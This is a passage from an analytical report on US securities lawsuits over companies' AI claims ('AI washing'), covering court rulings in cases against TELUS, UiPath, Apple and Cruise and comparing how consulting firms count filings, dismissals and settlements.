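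Marrero reviewed 33 statements, and his reasons show that little of what executives usually say about AI can support a fraud claim. He classed "heavy capabilities" and "premium provider" as puffery, "we are better positioned than most" as opinion, and "we anticipate demand starting to recover" as a protected forecast. The shareholders also challenged TELUS's risk warnings, arguing that the company had warned it might lose business to competitors when it was already losing it. Marrero said that TELUS had disclosed existing pressure on its prices, and that the shareholders were trying to turn a warning into a fraud.

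TELUS's chief executive admitted in 2024 that AI revenue was "still nascent" and that the company was trying to prove its capabilities. Marrero held that neither admission made the company's earlier claims about having AI false, since a company can have a working product that few customers want.

Marrero's treatment of the pilot projects is less convincing. Shareholders complained that TELUS had not told them how much of its AI work consisted of discounted trials. Marrero answered that TELUS had disclosed as early as February 2023 that it might run pilots. But the passage he quoted was about winning new clients in general, and it said only that a pilot "may also occur". An investor could have read it without suspecting that much of TELUS's AI business was experimental. This weakness in his reasoning probably didn't change the result, because the shareholders had no document or witness showing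 that executives knew their claims were false.

### Disputes about sales

UiPath's shareholders mainly alleged that the company had exaggerated the success of its turnaround, rather than that its software failed. As part of the turnaround, UiPath had rebranded itself in 2022 as an AI-powered "Business Automation Platform", hired a new chief executive and begun to focus on large customers. In May 2024 it brought back the previous chief executive and cut its revenue forecast for the year by $150 million.

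Judge John Cronan of the Southern District of New York dismissed the suit on 23 July 2025, with permission to amend, according to a summary on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles. He considered "larger, more strategic deals" too general to verify. Claims of "better execution" and improved "deal quality" were closer calls, but the shareholders had not pleaded scienter. They alleged motives that almost every executive has, such as keeping a job or hiding a mistake.

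The plaintiffs also alleged that UiPath had lied about investing in its sales staff. As evidence that the truth had come out, they cited the returning chief executive's remark that certain investments had "fallen short". Cronan found this too vague to establish loss causation. A company can invest as much as it promised and still get disappointing results, so the remark did not reveal that UiPath had failed to invest.

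On 6 June 2025, the Northern District of California dismissed a shareholder suit against Vicor, which makes power components for computers and other equipment. The suit concerned Vicor's statements about an AI-related deal with an important existing customer. According to Law360, the court found that Vicor had expressed expectations rather than promised a concrete deal, and that the shareholders had not adequately pleaded scienter. Like the Liggett suit against C3.ai, the case was about expected sales.

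### The suits against Apple and Oddity

Two suits closer to AI washing were still awaiting rulings on 27 May 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Related Securities Suits Will Surge With Market Enthusiasm* (2026), an article by lawyers who represent shareholders. One concerns Apple's promise of a "more personal" Siri voice assistant. Shareholders allege that Apple promoted the new Siri to sell iPhones when it had no working version and was not close to delivering one.

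According to Reuters' account in Firstpost's *Apple seeks dismissal of fraud lawsuit over Siri AI, Epic injunction* (2026), Apple replied that nothing shows it knew, when it presented its AI plans in June 2024, that two of the features would take longer than expected. The two sides are describing different kinds of statement. Shareholders can try to prove that no working Siri existed if Apple implied that one already did, but if Apple only predicted a release date, it can rely on the protection for forecasts and on the reasoning that helped Musk.

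In a different case, Apple has agreed to pay $250 million over its statements about AI. A judge gave the settlement preliminary approval on 17 July 2026, according to Mealey's *Judge Grants Preliminary OK To $250M Settlement For Apple’s Misleading AI Claims* (2026). It resolves claims about the features of new iPhones under California's unfair competition law and other laws. The plaintiffs in that case did not have to explain a fall in Apple's share price, so the settlement is weak evidence of what shareholders can prove.

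The other suit is against Oddity Tech, a beauty and wellness company. A short seller had described its AI as a basic questionnaire. But a questionnaire can supply the data for a sophisticated model, as a loan application does for Upstart's. The shareholders' case will be much stronger if they have a witness who knows what Oddity's software does with the answers.

### What the surviving claims had in common

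Three things helped the GigaCloud claim and the Level 4 claims against Cruise. The companies had made specific statements about what their technology was doing at the time, insiders described facts that contradicted those statements, and the companies had not already disclosed facts that made the statements true as investors would understand them. TELUS's shareholders mostly lacked both specific statements and contradictory accounts from insiders. The challenge to "fully driverless" failed because of earlier disclosures.

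These advantages still do not guarantee success. Ammann's statement about "the human out of the loop" was specific, and the defendants didn't deny that people helped operate the cars, but the claim failed because the plaintiffs lacked evidence about Ammann himself. GigaCloud's shareholders might also have lost if they had needed to prove scienter. Two successful examples are too few to support a firm rule, particularly since the judge decided the Cruise claims partly on gaps in the defendants' arguments.

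A court that denies a motion to dismiss has not found fraud. GigaCloud settled its whole case for $2.75 million, and the court gave final approval on 10 October 2025, according to Kessler Topaz's *GigaCloud Technology Inc. Securities Fraud Class Action*. No court decided whether its logistics ran on AI or on manual calculations. In the Cruise suit, investors were still asking Kumar to certify a class in late May 2026, according to Kim's *GM Investors Seek Cert. In Cruise AV Securities Fraud Suit* (2026). They had not yet proven that the cars fell short of Level 4.

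## What the counts of filings, dismissals and settlements show

Several consulting firms count AI-related securities suits. They also sell economic analysis and expert testimony for such cases, which gives them some reason to present AI litigation as a growing field. Their totals differ, largely because each firm defines "AI-related" differently, and include many suits that don't allege AI washing.

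### How the trackers count

Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026), compiled with Stanford Law School, counts a filing as AI-related if it meets two conditions. The company must develop AI models, make products used in AI infrastructure, or use AI models in its business. The allegations must also relate to AI, or to misstated or undisclosed risks of using it. The second condition is broad, and six of the 16 filings counted in 2025 concerned only AI hardware or infrastructure, as many as concerned only AI development.

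Charles River Associates (CRA) includes a wider range of suits. For *AI-related securities litigation* (2026), its staff searched court dockets for terms such as "machine learning" and "neural network", read the complaints, and kept those that fitted at least one of eight categories. They acknowledge that this involved some subjectivity. They also read the latest complaint in each suit, so they can pick up AI allegations that plaintiffs added later, whereas Cornerstone generally classifies suits by the first complaint.

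NERA, a third consulting firm, leaves out state-court suits. According to The D&O Diary, NERA counts suits over the same allegations separately if investors file them in different federal circuits, and adjusts the total if a court later combines them.

| AI-related filings | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cornerstone Research | 8 | 6 | 7 | 15 | 16 | 15 (January to June) |
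| CRA | 14 | 13 | 9 | 23 | 21 | 7 (January to March) |
| NERA | – | – | – | 16 | 17 | 18 (January to June) |

Cornerstone and CRA found that filings more than doubled between 2023 and 2024. But CRA's count was lowest in 2023, and its 2024 count is only about two-thirds higher than its count for 2021, the year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. For 2025, Cornerstone and NERA each counted one more filing than in 2024, while CRA counted two fewer.

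With numbers this small, a few law firms can shift the total. According to the 2025 edition of Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings*, three plaintiffs' firms filed 11 of that year's 16 first complaints. Twelve of the 16 suits came in the first half of the year.

Some of the suits that Cornerstone and Stanford count may not be about AI. In *Trends in AI-Related Securities Class Actions Through 2025*, a study for the consulting firm Secretariat, Shah, Riper and Nasta started with Stanford's 53 suits from 2020 to mid-2025 and removed seven whose complaints made no AI-specific allegations: DouYu, First American Financial, Humana, Match Group, Sema4, SoundHound AI and Zymergen. The SoundHound suit was much like the Liggett suit against C3.ai in this respect. Adding suits from the second half of 2025 brought Secretariat's total to 51.

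Removing Sema4, a health-testing company, is debatable. CRA kept it, quoting the complaint's description of its mission as using AI for personalised medicine. Dechert's *Securities and Derivative Litigation* describes what appears to be the same suit, in which a Connecticut federal court let claims proceed after former employees alleged that the company's health-data platform had never existed. If the platform was supposed to run on AI, the allegation is close to a typical example of AI washing.

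By any of these definitions, AI suits are a small part of securities litigation. Cornerstone's 16 AI filings were 7.7 per cent of the 207 securities class actions it counted in 2025. NERA also counted 207 suits that year, but only in federal courts. Flores, Starykh and Velikova put the AI share at 8 per cent in *Recent Trends in Securities Class Action Litigation*. CRA's figure is 10 per cent.

### How many suits allege AI washing

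Secretariat found AI-washing allegations in 33 of the 51 AI-related suits it counted, or 65 per cent. CRA found them in 37 of 87, or 43 per cent. The firms found similar numbers of AI-washing suits over slightly different periods, so they disagree mainly about which other suits to count as AI-related.

Secretariat and CRA also define AI washing differently. Secretariat includes companies that falsely credited AI with revenue or growth. CRA has a separate category for misleading statements about demand for AI products or the business results they bring. This is its largest category, with 67 of the 87 suits. CRA's AI-washing category covers suits alleging that a company's AI was worse than described. Of these 37 suits, 27 also make claims about demand or revenue.

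The suit against Opendoor, which buys and resells homes, is a clear example of AI washing. Shareholders allege that Opendoor said its pricing algorithm needed no human intervention, when people were setting the prices because the algorithm was "largely inaccurate". The suit against the chipmaker Skyworks is about demand. Shareholders say it oversold its ability to profit from people buying new phones for their AI features. CVS's shareholders allege almost the opposite of AI washing, that the company concealed its use of AI to deny insurance coverage for elderly patients' care.

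Even a single suit can be hard to classify. Secretariat uses the 2022 Upstart suit as its example of an algorithm failure. CRA describes it as partly AI washing, because a September 2025 complaint alleges that the lending platform was not fully automated and needed manual intervention.

A rough estimate is that plaintiffs filed 20 AI-washing suits in 2024 and 2025. Applying CRA's AI-washing share to its 44 filings from those years gives 19, and applying Secretariat's share to Cornerstone's 31 gives 20. Both calculations assume that AI washing was as common in those two years as in the full samples. Cornerstone counted 433 securities class actions of all kinds over the same period.

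Stempel reported in 2025 that accusations of AI washing were driving the rise in AI-related suits. CRA's breakdown suggests a broader cause, since so many of the suits concern disappointing sales. CFO Dive quoted Alexander Aganin of Cornerstone, whose explanation fits the breakdown better. He said that investors expect AI companies to grow quickly, so a setback can cause a large fall in the share price, and a suit may follow.

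More companies also talk about AI than before. Law360's *Midyear Trends, Takeaways as Securities Class Actions Surge* (2026) points out that filings could therefore rise even if plaintiffs were no more inclined to sue over any given statement about AI. Testing this would require knowing how many companies made significant claims about AI each year, which the trackers' counts of suits don't show. CRA suggests that the SEC's first AI-washing cases may have encouraged private suits, but AI filings rose again in 2026 after total SEC enforcement had fallen.

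### The 2026 surge and the size of the losses

NERA's *Federal Filings Rise in the First Half of 2026* (2026) reports 18 AI-related suits out of 118 in six months, more than in all of 2025. Cornerstone counted 15, nearly matching its total for 2025, and described 2026 as on pace for 30. Doubling the mid-2025 count in the same way would have predicted 24 suits for that year, but investors filed 16. The mix had also changed, with five of Cornerstone's 15 suits involving data centres and none involving self-driving vehicles.

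Those 15 AI suits made up 13 per cent of Cornerstone's core filings, which exclude suits over mergers, but 73 per cent of its disclosure dollar loss ($385 billion of $529 billion). For each suit, disclosure dollar loss is the fall in the company's total market value from the trading day before the class period ends to the trading day after.

Disclosure dollar loss is much larger than the damages shareholders could win. If the invented company whose staff priced its orders by hand had 100 million shares, the fall in its share price from $12 to $9 would be a disclosure dollar loss of $300 million. But investors who bought during the class period might have held only 30 million of those shares, and 60 cents of the $3 drop came from the wider market. Damages would then be at most $72 million, before the statutory cap.

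The measure includes the effect of all the news that came out at the end of the class period, whether or not it related to the suit. It is also not evidence of fraud. If the invented company had been honest and its shares had fallen by the same amount, a suit against it would have added the same $300 million to Cornerstone's total.

Cornerstone also publishes a maximum dollar loss, which measures the fall from the company's highest market value during the class period and so includes the effects of even more unrelated news. By the end of its class period, Upstart had lost about 95 per cent of its peak value of $30.3 billion, according to CRA. Rising interest rates probably caused some of that fall.

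Suits against a few giant companies account for most of these totals. Two AI suits made up $1,235 billion, or 66 per cent, of the maximum dollar loss for the first half of 2026, while the other 13 AI suits made up about 6 per cent. Joseph Grundfest, a Stanford law professor and former SEC commissioner, acknowledged in Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings Surge in the First Half of 2026* (2026) that "a small number of high-impact matters" can influence the trends.

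Grundfest argued earlier, in Cornerstone Research's *Overall Size of Securities Class Action Filings Reached New Heights in 2025*, that rising losses suggest large future settlements. *Securities Class Action Trends* (Brien, De Jarnette and colleagues, 2026) gives this some support, reporting Cornerstone's finding that estimated investor losses are the most important determinant of the size of a fraud settlement. But the median settlement in the first half of 2026 was only 5.4 per cent of estimated losses, and a suit that a judge dismisses pays nothing.

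### Dismissals

Lawyers for companies and lawyers for shareholders give different accounts of how AI suits fare. A 2025 Law360 article by lawyers at Alston & Bird, which advises companies, examined nine rulings on motions to dismiss in suits filed between January 2023 and June 2025. In all nine, the court granted the motion "in whole or in part", and the article concluded that AI suits were no more likely to survive than average. The firm's *Securities Class Action Filings Surge in the First Half of 2026* (2026) recommends that companies engage lawyers early to vet what they disclose about AI.

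Grouping full and partial dismissals together as "in whole or in part" makes the record sound worse for shareholders than it was. Some claims survive a partial dismissal and can lead to a settlement, as they did in the GigaCloud case. The General Motors ruling was also partial, so shareholders kept some claims in at least two of the nine cases.

NERA instead groups partial rulings with denials. According to its figures for all securities suits from 2016 to 2025, as reported by The D&O Diary, judges granted 62 per cent of the motions to dismiss they decided and denied 38 per cent at least in part. At that rate, shareholders would keep some claims in three or four cases out of nine. Even if they did so only in GigaCloud and General Motors, chance alone would produce two or fewer such cases more than a quarter of the time. The Law360 article's conclusion is therefore reasonable, but nine rulings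 are too few to reveal a modest difference in either direction.

Shah and colleagues cite the same nine rulings to argue that AI suits are no easier for shareholders to get past a motion to dismiss, so their study adds no independent support. The nine rulings also leave out older suits, such as the one against Upstart, in which some claims survived a motion to dismiss in 2023.

Lawyers at Bleichmar Fonti & Auld, a firm that represents shareholders, made the opposing claim in a Bloomberg Government article. They wrote that AI suits tend to settle more often than other securities suits and are "dismissed less frequently". They gave no figures for this, but they had just cited Cornerstone's counts, and Cornerstone's 2025 edition contains a comparison consistent with their claim. Cornerstone gives percentages as of the end of 2025, and readers can use its yearly counts to calculate the number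 of suits those percentages represent.

| Year filed | AI suits | AI suits dismissed | Other suits dismissed | AI suits settled | Other suits settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 8 | 3 (38%) | 56% | 4 (50%) | 37% |
| 2022 | 6 | 2 (33%) | 51% | 2 (33%) | 25% |
| 2023 | 7 | 4 (57%) | 46% | 1 (14%) | 21% |
| 2024 | 15 | 5 (33%) | 36% | 1 (7%) | 6% |

The shareholders' lawyers' claim holds for suits filed in 2021 and 2022 but not for those filed in 2023. The differences amount to very few cases. One more dismissal among the 2022 suits would have raised the dismissal rate for AI suits to 50 per cent, almost the same as for other suits. Of all 36 AI suits, 14 were dismissed and eight settled. At the rates for other suits from the same years, about 16 would have been dismissed and seven settled.

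Cooley's *Securities Class Action Trends in 2025* (2026) attributes the higher dismissal rate for 2023 suits to courts becoming more familiar with AI. That rate is based on four dismissals out of seven, too few to support the explanation, and the rate for 2024 suits is slightly below average again.

The type of claim may matter more. In CRA's sample, 13 of the 27 AI suits filed in 2021 and 2022 included a Section 11 claim, compared with two of the 21 filed in 2025. Section 11 claims are easier to plead than fraud claims, which could explain why fewer of the earlier suits ended in dismissal. If so, the earlier results are a poor guide to the newer suits, nearly all of which depend on proving fraud.

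A case counted as "dismissed" was not necessarily rejected by a judge. *Securities Class Action Trends* (Brien, De Jarnette and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for every class action resolved without a settlement, and also for dismissals under appeal. NERA found that plaintiffs voluntarily dropped 21 per cent of the suits in which defendants had moved to dismiss.

Nine of the 15 AI suits filed in 2024 were still open at the end of 2025. Dismissals usually come sooner than settlements. In 2025, the median time from filing was 1.6 years for dismissals and 3.3 years for settlements. Early counts for a group of suits therefore include a larger share of its eventual dismissals than of its eventual settlements. The judge in the Innodata suit, which was filed in February 2024, did not rule on the motion to dismiss until April 2026, too late to be included in Cornerstone's comparison.

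### Settlements

Shah and colleagues found eight AI-related suits with final settlement amounts by 30 January 2026. The median was $4.075 million and the mean $32.98 million. The e-commerce company Aterian paid the least, $1.3 million, and TuSimple, which developed self-driving lorries, paid the most, $189 million. Without TuSimple, the mean falls to about $10.7 million, still far above the median. These figures together imply that at least one other settlement exceeded $25 million.

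The median AI settlement was low for securities litigation. Shah and colleagues put the recent median for all securities class actions at nearly $13 million, and NERA's figure for 2025 was $17.3 million. The averages were closer. NERA's average for all settlements in 2025 was $40 million, not far above the AI average with TuSimple included. With only eight AI cases, one large settlement can determine whether the group looks low or nearly typical, and Shah and colleagues advise looking at each settlement individually.

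These settlements provide little information about the suits that followed the AI boom. Cornerstone recorded eight AI suits as settled by the end of 2025, and investors had filed six of them in 2021 or 2022. By the first half of 2026, the median time from filing to settlement for all securities suits had lengthened to 3.7 years. At that pace, a suit filed in 2024 that settles would typically do so in late 2027 or 2028.
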